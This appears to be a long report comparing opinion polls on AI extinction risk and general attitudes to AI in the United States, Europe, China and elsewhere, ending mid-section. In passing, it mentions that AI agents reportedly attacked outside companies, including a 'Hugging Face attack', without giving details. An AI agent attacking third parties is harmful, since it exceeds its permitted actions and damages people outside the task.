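When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who fears that AI will escape everyone's control has a reason to want all countries to slow down, while someone who mainly fears what a hostile government would do with AI may want their own country to win the AI race.

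The gap between the two polls that asked about likelihood is more surprising. The share who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity in the 2025 poll was almost twice the share who thought it was likely to cause extinction in the 2026 poll, even though public alarm about AI had grown in between. The earlier poll covered all adults and the later one only registered voters, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. The wording may be part of the reason, because "destroy humanity" could also describe a world in which people survive but lose their work, their freedom or their attachment to each other, while "extinct" is harder to misread that way.

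In the Yahoo and YouGov poll, 60% of respondents also thought it likely that AI would become advanced enough to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, and 63% thought it likely that humans would become unable to control it. At least 13% must have thought it likely both that AI would help solve such problems and that it would destroy humanity. Those beliefs could be consistent if AI helped solve the problems first, but some people may just have been agreeing that AI will be very powerful.

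Belief may have risen over the summer, between The Argument's poll and Public First's. In that time, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies, and more than a thousand AI employees signed the letter on pacing. The nearest match to The Argument's 27% is probably the 37% of Americans who told Public First that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. Because the two polls asked different questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the ten-point difference is a real change and how much is due to wording.

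In 2023, YouGov redesigned its American question to try to reduce this kind of problem. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked only those who had not called this impossible how concerned they were. An earlier version followed a question about pausing AI, which might have put people in a negative frame of mind. Quinnipiac's question asks everyone how concerned they are, including those who think it can't happen.

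#### The same problem in Germany

Comparing separate polls can exaggerate how much Germans and Americans differ. When Public First asked both populations the same question in the same week, the gap was at most eight points. In a poll by Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, 49% of respondents feared that AI that acts on its own could wipe out humanity, according to etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026). That is 24 points below Quinnipiac's 73% for Americans.

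Bitkom's figure is also lower than Public First's figure for Germany, which was at least 55%. Concern may have fallen slightly in the three weeks between the polls, but their methods also differed. Bitkom surveyed 1,006 people aged 16 and over by telephone in the second week of October, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Umfrage* (2026), while Public First surveyed people online. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they expect the end of humanity than to tick a box. Bitkom's question was also narrower because it excluded people using AI as a weapon. In the same survey, 80% saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, so Germans, like Americans, worry more about misuse than about AI acting alone.

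### Party and age

Views can differ more within a country than between countries. In Bitkom's survey, 61% of Germans aged 65 and over feared that autonomous AI could wipe out humanity, compared with 34% of those aged 16 to 29. That 27-point gap is almost three times the range across the six countries in Public First's poll. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a country with a younger population than Germany's would appear less worried even if people of the same age held the same views in both. But it may not hold, given how many young French adults wanted a pause.

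In the United States, the main division is political, and it has changed direction. A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by Business Insider, found that 61% of adults saw AI as an existential threat to humanity, including 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's. A YouGov poll that August, described in iHeart's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023), found almost no difference between the parties, with 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats saying AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

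By September 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Adding up the figures in The Blaze gives 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk. In each group, 17% thought destruction was almost certain. Most of the difference came from the "significant" answer, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. The 11-point gap between the two groups is larger than the gap between the United States and any of the other five countries.

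These polls used different questions, and Trump's 2020 and 2024 voters are not all the same people. Better evidence comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares concern in 2023 and 2026. The division opened up because the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

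In the United States, belief rose 19 points within one political camp in about three years, which is a reason not to treat public belief as a fixed national trait. A gap in belief between countries measured in one year may have closed or reversed by the time a government acts on it. The national figure of 63% also overstates the pressure the American president faced from his own supporters in 2026, because he was elected by the less worried half of the population.

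### What people say without prompting

In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, 7% of Americans surveyed by the Existential Risk Observatory named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of human extinction. The figure has since risen to 34%.

This doesn't mean that a third of Americans expect AI to end humanity, since people who think extinction is very unlikely can still name its most likely causes. That may be why more people name AI unprompted than told The Argument's pollsters that extinction from AI was likely. News coverage also makes people think of a subject, whether or not it convinces them.

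In the United Kingdom, Rethink Priorities found that 9% named AI unprompted in 2024. Comparing this with the American 34% doesn't show how far belief differs between the two countries, because the surveys were done at different times. British opinion has also moved since then. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* was published after a week of warnings about the technology, though it covers AI's impact in general, not just extinction. On Public First's question, Britons were about as likely as Americans to see a serious risk.

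### Belief is not the same as motivation

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than voters overall to treat AI as a leading political issue, allowing for rounding. Roughly 7% of them ranked it among their top two issues, compared with 6% of the whole sample. Only about 2% of all voters both thought extinction from AI was likely and ranked AI in their top two.

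*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, reports a messaging experiment with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the least persuasive theme. The paper argues that campaigners should not open with it, partly because people avoid reminders of their own mortality. It also finds little strong evidence that warnings from well-known experts had made the public more interested in regulating AI.

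The test took place before the events of 2026, and an audience that has read about AI agents attacking real companies might respond differently to the same message. A low score may also mean that people didn't believe the message, that they believed it but preferred not to think about it, or that they already agreed with it. The last explanation is more plausible than it was a few years ago, because well over half of Americans now see at least a moderate risk.

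These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a slowdown possible by warning people in other countries about AI. Even if the warnings closed the belief gap, the people they convinced might care as little about AI when they vote as most Americans who already believe in the risk do.

### Where nobody has asked

All these figures come from North America and western Europe. None of the polls covered Japan, South Korea, India, Russia, Brazil, Australia, or any country in Africa or the Middle East. Pollsters also do not appear to have put the same extinction question to representative samples in both the United States and China. The argument about a rival's indifference depends on that comparison, so the belief gap it describes is still an assumption.

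Public First's comparison is more informative about America's allies than about its main competitor. The British, Canadian and French publics are about as worried as the American public. But according to Digi24, the European Union has almost no developers of frontier models, and the French company Mistral comes closest to being one. Fear in these allied countries may help a coordinated slowdown diplomatically, but it restrains few of the companies that could overtake an American developer.

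Pollsters have asked whether AI does more good than harm in many more countries than they have asked about extinction. The answers are not a safe substitute for extinction questions, because a population can be hopeful about AI and still include many people who think it might kill everyone. Bitkom found that 56% of Germans saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity, while 49% feared that it could wipe humanity out, so at least 5% held both opinions. Among people aged 65 and over, the overlap was at least 10%.

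## Attitudes to AI around the world and how far they can be compared

In September 2026 two American polling organisations published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other, with titles that suggested opposite attitudes to AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) came out on 17 September. Five days later Gallup published *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), which used a survey run with Microsoft and reported that optimism outweighed concern across the countries covered.

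Both surveys, and the figures Sacks quoted on Chinese and American optimism, measured general concern. People often use such results to judge how afraid a rival's population is.

### What the large surveys found

Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026, and also surveyed Americans twice, the second time in late June. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. One question asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In the median country, 37% were more concerned and 41% felt both equally. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Answers about work were more pessimistic. In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults expected AI to reduce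 the number of jobs over the next 20 years than to increase it.

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, using the World Bank's categories.

| Median share of adults who | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
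| Are not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard or read nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

People in the richer countries are more worried about AI on every measure, but people in the poorer ones are no more likely to be mainly excited, and many have mixed feelings or no firm view. On Pew's evidence alone, it would be wrong to call the middle-income countries enthusiastic.

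Gallup's results look much more hopeful. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country, with margins of error between 2.2 and 4.9 points. On average, 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. These figures add up to 113%, so on average at least 13% must have had both kinds of feeling. Curiosity was the most common emotion, at 64%, compared with 39% for happiness and 34% for excitement, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. Gallup counts curiosity as positive, although people can be curious about something that frightens them.

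Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Among people who had heard of AI, 74% of Americans said they were worried, followed by 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada, 63% in the United Kingdom, 61% in New Zealand and 60% in Ireland. Malta came eighth, at 57%. These were all the high-income Western countries in the survey. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because people there use AI a lot and still worry about it.

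Gallup also asked whether AI would mostly help or harm people in the respondent's country. In China 93% expected it to help, and in Vietnam 91%, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). The figure was 77% in Singapore, 69% in Israel and 36% in the United States. The 57-point gap between China and the United States is wider than the 44-point gap that Sacks quoted.

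The label "worried West" may be too broad. English is the main language in five of the seven countries and an official language in Malta, and Gallup had no results for Germany or France at the time. YouGov's survey of nine Western countries also found that English-speaking countries were more negative than western European ones. The share of people who believed AI will destroy more jobs than it creates ranged from 45% to 66%, with Britain and Australia both at 66%.

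Language does not fully explain why concern about AI differs between countries. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), based on a survey of 25 countries, found that roughly half of adults were mainly concerned about AI in Italy, Brazil and Greece, as well as in the United States and Australia. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the lowest figures were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India.

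Other large surveys have found similar attitudes in Asia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several of them, including Pew's, the Ipsos AI Monitor and a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic, and North America and Europe as more sceptical. Attitudes vary across Africa. More than two-thirds of Nigerians told Gallup that AI would mostly improve daily life, but Malawi and Egypt were among the least hopeful countries.

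### Why some countries worry more

None of the usual explanations fits every country, and most of the evidence for them consists of correlations.

#### Income

Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* gives a correlation of 0.60 between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) per person and the share of its adults who expect AI to reduce jobs. GDP per person therefore accounts statistically for 36% of the variation between countries (0.60 squared). Singapore is an exception to the pattern, with a GDP per person close to $100,000 but 46% of adults expecting fewer jobs, compared with 76% in Australia.

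Pew found that GDP per person was much less closely related to the balance of concern and excitement about AI than to expectations about jobs. In South Korea, 76% of adults expect AI to reduce jobs, a share that only Australia matches, but 18% are mainly concerned about AI.

Pew's comparison also covers only high-income and middle-income countries, leaving out the poorest. Gallup's survey includes some of those, and Afghanistan and Malawi were near the bottom for hope about AI. The share of people who expect AI to help is low in some very rich countries and some very poor ones, and highest in places such as China and Vietnam, so it doesn't fall steadily as national income rises.

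Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, and in 15 of Pew's countries people aged 50 and over were more likely to be mainly concerned than those under 35. But people of the same age also differ greatly between countries. In 2025, 18% of Greek adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 55% of Americans of that age in 2026.

#### Awareness

An article in the Hindustan Times suggests that people in poorer countries may worry less about AI because they know less about it. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. The share of people who have heard or read a lot about AI is 53% in Singapore and 4% in Bangladesh, and the correlation between this share and GDP per person across countries is 0.74.

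Within countries, though, people who have heard more about AI are often less concerned or more excited about it. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. In South Korea in 2025, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

Both findings can be true. Countries where people hear a lot about AI also differ from other countries in wealth, politics and the kind of work people do, and any of these could cause the worry. Comparing Germans with each other removes some of these other causes, because they have most of these things in common. If information alone made people worried, well-informed Germans should be more worried than other Germans. But people who already like a technology may read more about it, so this comparison is also imperfect.

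The Hindustan Times also cites the United States, where the share of people who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled after 2022 while concern rose. The full Pew series, which The Living Library reproduces, weakens that argument.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
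| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The whole increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Growing awareness can't have been the only cause unless it also stopped in 2023. Recent changes in other countries don't fit this explanation well either. Nigeria and the United Kingdom had two of the largest increases in awareness between 2025 and 2026, 14 and 10 points, but neither is among the five countries where Pew reports a rise in the share who are mainly concerned. In Hungary, though, awareness rose by 11 points and concern by 6.

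Awareness of AI may affect people's specific expectations more than their overall feelings about it. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. Some of that difference is because people who had heard little about AI were more likely to say they were unsure.

#### Jobs and growth

Attitudes to AI may depend on whether people expect it to make their country richer or to replace them. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* cites a World Bank study which found that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and over 14% in advanced economies, where more people work in knowledge-intensive professions. In the polling it quotes, 64% of respondents in the Asia-Pacific region and 56% in Latin America said they were excited about products and services that use AI, compared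 with 29% in North America.

Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam, similarly told Cave that he found mostly excitement about AI there, where human workers can still compete with AI agents on cost. Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research, added that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development.

This explanation fits the contrast between Vietnam and the United States better than it fits South Korea, where most people expect job losses but few are mainly concerned about AI. South Koreans may expect the gains to outweigh the losses, or they may trust that people who lose out will get help, but Pew's questions can't show which.

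#### Trust in government

People who think the authorities can manage AI have less reason to fear it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks (IT-Online, *Concern grows over AI in our daily lives*, 2025). Indians were among the least concerned about AI that year, and Greeks among the most. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI, and Democrats later became more worried than Republicans about AI destroying humanity.

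Bangladesh is an exception. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people there trusted their country to regulate AI, but Gallup found Bangladesh among the least hopeful countries. Since only 4% of Bangladeshis had heard a lot about AI, their answers about regulating it may reflect confidence in the state more than views on AI policy.

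A similar problem may affect trust questions elsewhere. Among Peruvians, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. If people answer mainly according to whether they like a government, trust and optimism about AI could be correlated because people who are content with how things are going report more of both.

#### News coverage and national mood

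Gault (2026) notes in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that company insiders had spent months telling Americans that AI could end all life on Earth. People in Britain, Ireland, Canada and New Zealand can read the same English-language coverage, which might help explain why they are worried too.

Pew's surveys of Americans give this idea little support for recent years. The share who were mainly concerned about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, even though warnings about it had become far more common. The 2026 survey ended on 28 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show any effect of the summer's news. Coverage might also have mattered more in 2023, when most people were forming a first impression of AI. But the Netherlands, where English is a second language, was more worried than Britain, and Singapore, where English is a working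 language, was far more hopeful.

Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, suggested another possibility to Gault, that people already under stress may carry that feeling over to their view of AI. This could apply to Egypt and Palestine, and perhaps to the United States, but he said Gallup's data couldn't separate reactions to AI from the wider mood.

He was equally cautious about the effect of using AI. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried it. If more use simply reduced worry, people who had never tried AI would be the most worried. Some of the less frequent users may have been put off by what they saw.

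### How far the answers can be compared

#### One feeling or several

Pew and Gallup could count the same person differently. Someone who is both curious about AI and worried by it has to choose one of Pew's three answers, probably "equally concerned and excited". In Gallup's survey, the same person says yes to both emotions and is counted in both totals.

*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes how Gallup tested its draft questionnaire in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. One question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. Many refused to choose, and one Indian participant said they were "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with a separate yes-or-no item for each emotion. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, the summary of the French polling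 company's fifth annual AI Monitor, also reports that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

Trends also depend on which question is asked. Pew's measure of American concern barely changed between 2023 and 2026. In a separate series with Bentley University, Gallup found that American attitudes became more positive for two years and then less positive in 2026, especially among young adults.

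#### Middle answers and the habit of agreeing

Survey respondents in some cultures are more likely to pick a middle option. In South Korea, 61% of adults chose "equally concerned and excited", compared with 37% in the United States, so this tendency could make South Koreans seem calmer than they are.

A South Korean preference for middle answers can't explain the gap, which widens from 34 to 39 percentage points when those answers are left out. Among the remaining respondents, 46% of South Koreans (18 of every 39) and 85% of Americans (52 of every 61) were mainly concerned.

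Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Ipsos (2026) reports that people in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia are among the most worried about environmental collapse and also especially willing to think that AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs. Ipsos suggests that people who dislike the status quo may be more open to change. The same pattern could also appear if many respondents simply agreed with both statements out of habit.

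The habit of saying yes to survey questions would also inflate Gallup's yes-or-no results, but it would raise reported worry as well as happiness. No country outside the West had a larger share of worried people than Ireland, where it was 60%. This habit is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for Chinese and Vietnamese optimism.

#### People who don't know

Poorer countries have more respondents who are unsure about AI, and these respondents count as neither worried nor hopeful. In India, 29% of adults expected AI to reduce jobs and 35% were unsure, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*. Among Indians who gave an opinion, about 45% expected fewer jobs.

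The same adjustment changes the overall pattern less. Based on Pew's medians, about 71% of people with an opinion in high-income countries expected fewer jobs (55 out of 78), compared with about 55% in middle-income countries (36 out of 66). The gap shrinks from 19 points to 16, which suggests that uncertainty accounts for a small part of the difference. These figures are approximate because the medians for different answers can come from different countries.

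Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI about their attitudes to it. In the median country, 81% of adults had heard of AI, but in Malawi only 12% had. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in Malawi, so the country's place among the least hopeful is based on the answers of roughly 120 people. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about nine points for a sample of that size.

#### Who takes part

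Online panels are a cheap way to poll many countries at once. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults online for Google in September and October 2025, across 21 countries including India and Brazil. In countries where many people have poor internet access, such panels miss rural, older and less educated people, whose views of AI may differ from those of the people surveyed.

Pew's results suggest that an online panel would tend to make a country look more hopeful about AI than it is, especially where few people are online. Better-educated people had heard more about AI in every country Pew surveyed, and in many countries people who had heard more were also more optimistic. In Greece in 2025, 20% of those online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. An online panel might not understate fear by much, though, since some of the people it leaves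 out would have answered "not sure".

An interviewer's presence may also affect people's answers, as it may have in the German polls on extinction, so an online survey in one country is hard to compare with face-to-face interviews in another.

#### Translation and the meaning of AI

Participants in Gallup's test interviews usually understood "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup's final version listed common uses and named tools familiar in each country. This gives respondents something concrete to judge, but people in different countries may be judging different products.

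Words for feelings also vary in strength between languages. Gallup's tests included no participants from China, Vietnam or the Arab world, where some of the survey's most extreme results came from. Lau and Nugroho say Gallup will monitor whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers, and whether people who don't use AI can give meaningful ones, as it collects data from more than 140 countries.

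#### Sponsors

Microsoft and Google sell AI products, and KPMG sells advice to companies that use them. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything by asking about benefits and everyday usefulness instead of dangers. Pew Research Center has no such commercial interest. Its main funder is a charitable trust, according to its report *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

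A survey's sponsor affects how countries rank less than how positive the results seem. Gallup and Pew both found Americans among the most worried and Israelis among the most hopeful, although Microsoft helped pay for only one of the surveys. Agreement between independent surveys on which countries worry more is better evidence than any single percentage.

### Why general concern is a weak guide to fear of extinction

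Suppose someone thinks AI has a 95% chance of improving life and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If Gallup asks whether AI will mostly help or harm people in their country, they can honestly answer that it will help. That answer reflects the outcome they think most likely, but the argument for slowing down AI is mainly about an outcome that many of its supporters think is less than 50% likely.

One of Gallup's South African test participants was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the 15th employee of his company. He was also uneasy about jobs and feared that "this thing is gonna kill us". A survey that recorded only his enthusiasm would miss the fear that is relevant to a slowdown in AI development.

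People also distinguish between their own prospects and everyone else's. In YouGov's nine countries, only 16–27% of working people worried about AI's effect on their current job, although the most common view in every country was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a similar but milder split in Gallup's survey. Most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but most expected it to benefit their country in only 18. The survival of humanity is a much larger matter than benefit to a country, and answers about daily life give no information about people's views on it.

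The 71% of Americans who told Pew that AI would reduce jobs include people whose only worry about AI is jobs. Many of them might prefer a tax on automation or better retraining to a slowdown in frontier AI.

Countries that differ in how much they worry about AI can still hold similar views on extinction risk. In Gallup's survey, Americans were ten points more likely than Canadians to be worried about AI, and eleven points more likely than Britons. On Public First's extinction question, however, slightly fewer Americans than Canadians or Britons saw at least a moderate risk, and the three figures were within about two points of each other. Anyone who used Gallup's figures to estimate the gap in belief about extinction would have greatly overestimated it. The comparison is rough because the two polls differ in timing and in whom they counted, but the difference between their results is large.

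General concern about AI and concern about extinction may also change differently over time. Pew found as much concern among Americans in 2026 as in 2023, while YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen by 19 points. Pew's figure could have stayed the same despite such a shift if people who were already worried about jobs or fakes began to worry about extinction too.

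#### Fear of losing control

Survey questions about losing control of AI are more relevant to existential risk than questions about AI in daily life. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026. The survey covered rich countries as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Respondents ranked AI above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries as a concern. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists loss of human control over advanced AI and job losses among the fears about AI.

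Several of these countries were among the most hopeful about AI in other surveys, so a population that likes AI may still rank it high among its concerns. But the finding doesn't show that people in Vietnam or Nigeria fear losing control of AI as much as people in Canada do, because a ranking across all 15 countries can hide large differences between them. People who rank AI high may also be thinking mainly about its effect on work.

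Even a clear national figure for how many people expect humans to lose control of AI would overstate how many expect extinction. In the Yahoo and YouGov poll, more Americans thought humans were likely to lose control of AI than thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, so some apparently expect humanity to lose control and survive.

Chahal told Cave that when governments promote AI for the sake of growth, this "doesn't necessarily mean they're unconcerned about catastrophic risks", though they may give those risks a lower priority. Officials may worry privately even where the public is optimistic about AI and industrial policy is ambitious. Neither public optimism nor industrial policy shows what a government would do if a rival offered to slow down.

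## What people in China think about AI risk

Chinese respondents have repeatedly given hopeful answers about AI in surveys, including Gallup's. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 69% think the benefits outweigh the risks. Pollsters have asked people in China much less often whether AI could end humanity, and the most detailed answers come from students at two universities.

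### Students at Peking and Tsinghua

Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. They used online platforms open only to current students, paid each respondent up to 20 yuan, and reported the results in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral or uncertain | Disagree |
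|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
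| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |

The summary at the top of the published article misprints two of these results. It gives 31% for regulation, where the body has 85.3%, and 7% for the view that AI won't be safe without cooperation, where the body has 60.7%.

The last row comes closest to measuring belief in existential risk. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, about 27 points more than the share of students who agreed. But the students had a neutral option and said whether they agreed, rather than how likely they thought it was. They also differ from American adults in age and education, not just nationality.

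The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so the ranking is not evidence that people in China take the risk less seriously than Americans do.

Corvino and Li also asked the students which risk from AI concerned them most. Surveillance and loss of privacy got the most first-choice votes, at 26.6%, and existential risk came second. With lower choices included, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. Some students apparently thought extinction was unlikely but still considered it one of the worst things AI might do.

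Chinese respondents were also more worried about AI's effects on their own lives than their optimism suggests. About 31% were worried, while 49% worried little or not at all. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of American adults worried little or not at all.

Of the students, 35% supported a six-month pause, and more opposed it. The question was about a worldwide pause, so the fear that China would fall behind by stopping alone was no reason to object. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a pause. Corvino and Li report a poll of Chinese respondents by Zeng Yi's Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI, in which 27.4% wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models. If those were alternative answers to one question, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close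 to the share of students who did. Like the students, these respondents preferred rules to a pause, and 91% supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

The answers about cooperation are harder to interpret. The 60.7% who disagreed with the statement include students who think China and the United States must work together to make AI safe, but may also include students who expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries do. "Safely" also covers dangers other than extinction, since most of these students did not think AI threatened the human race.

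These results are two and a half years old, and Chinese students may have changed their minds since then, as many American liberals did. The results also cover an elite, and Corvino and Li warn against applying them to the whole population. The students' views still matter because many of them will work in the ministries, universities and companies that shape Chinese AI.

### The wider public

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 adults in mainland China online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). It used the national census to set the sample's mix of age, sex, region and urban or rural residence. Fewer than 20% named technological development as a main reason for insecurity in the world, while over half named regional conflicts, economic conditions and competition between great powers.

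Respondents to the same survey expressed more worry when asked a more specific question. The centre asked how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, including uncontrolled general AI and super AI "becoming a reality". About three in ten rated that threat high or very high, and about six in ten rated it at least medium. These figures are approximate because the published shares for each threat add up to slightly more than 100%. Uncontrolled AI averaged 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, which ranked it 13th of the 17 threats but above nuclear war (2.66) and terrorism (2.63).

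The Tsinghua survey's six in ten is close to Public First's 55–65% for Western countries. But its question was about danger to China, and some respondents may have imagined a powerful American system used against their country. Respondents rated strategic competition with the United States as the highest threat, at 3.60, and rated a foreign technological blockade at 3.28. A Chinese citizen with these concerns might hear an American call to slow down AI as another attempt to hold China back.

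#### The same questions in nine countries

The best comparison between China and the West comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of attitudes to military AI. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries for the study between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. The table gives the average answers.

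| Country | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity | We risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions | AI will help humanity address existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 4.12 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.34 | 4.24 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 4.44 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.13 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 4.73 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.03 |
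| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.15 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 5.14 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 4.50 |

On average, Chinese respondents leaned towards agreeing that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. Their average was 0.70 points lower than the American one, well outside the margin of error of about 0.15. But it was almost the same as Italy's, so lower concern about this risk is not limited to China or to authoritarian states.

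Translation affects some of these comparisons. The German version says uncontrolled AI development "will" be an existential threat to humanity, where the English says "could". Fewer people are likely to agree with the stronger statement, so the German average is probably too low for a fair comparison. The versions for China, Taiwan and Italy mention threats to human survival, which is harder to misread than "existential threats", and this could explain part of the gap between China and the United States.

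Taiwan is a better match, since its respondents read almost the same sentence in a closely related written language. They were nearly as hopeful as people in mainland China that AI would help humanity deal with existential threats, but 0.44 points more inclined to think that unchecked AI could be an existential threat itself. The difference was 0.91 points on the question about losing control over their lives. So people can be about as optimistic about AI's benefits as those in mainland China and still see its dangers much as Europeans do.

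Ipsos used an online panel, so the sample has the usual coverage gaps. Jungherr and colleagues checked whether their questions about military AI worked the same way in every country and concluded that readers should treat national averages as approximate. They report no such check for the questions about AI's risks.

Across the nine countries, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each extra point on the risk scale. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they offer two possible explanations. People who think AI is powerful and expect other states to build it may want their own army to have it, or a high risk score may partly reflect a belief that AI is important. If the first explanation is right, making the Chinese public more afraid of AI could strengthen its support for racing.

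### Why the answers are so hopeful

People in China are optimistic about AI, but many also worry about it. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the Chinese results from its study with the University of Melbourne, reports that only 10% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 67% are concerned about negative outcomes. So at least 57% are concerned about AI but don't think its risks outweigh its benefits. There are three common explanations for the optimism, and they differ in what they imply about fear of extinction.

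#### Experience of growth

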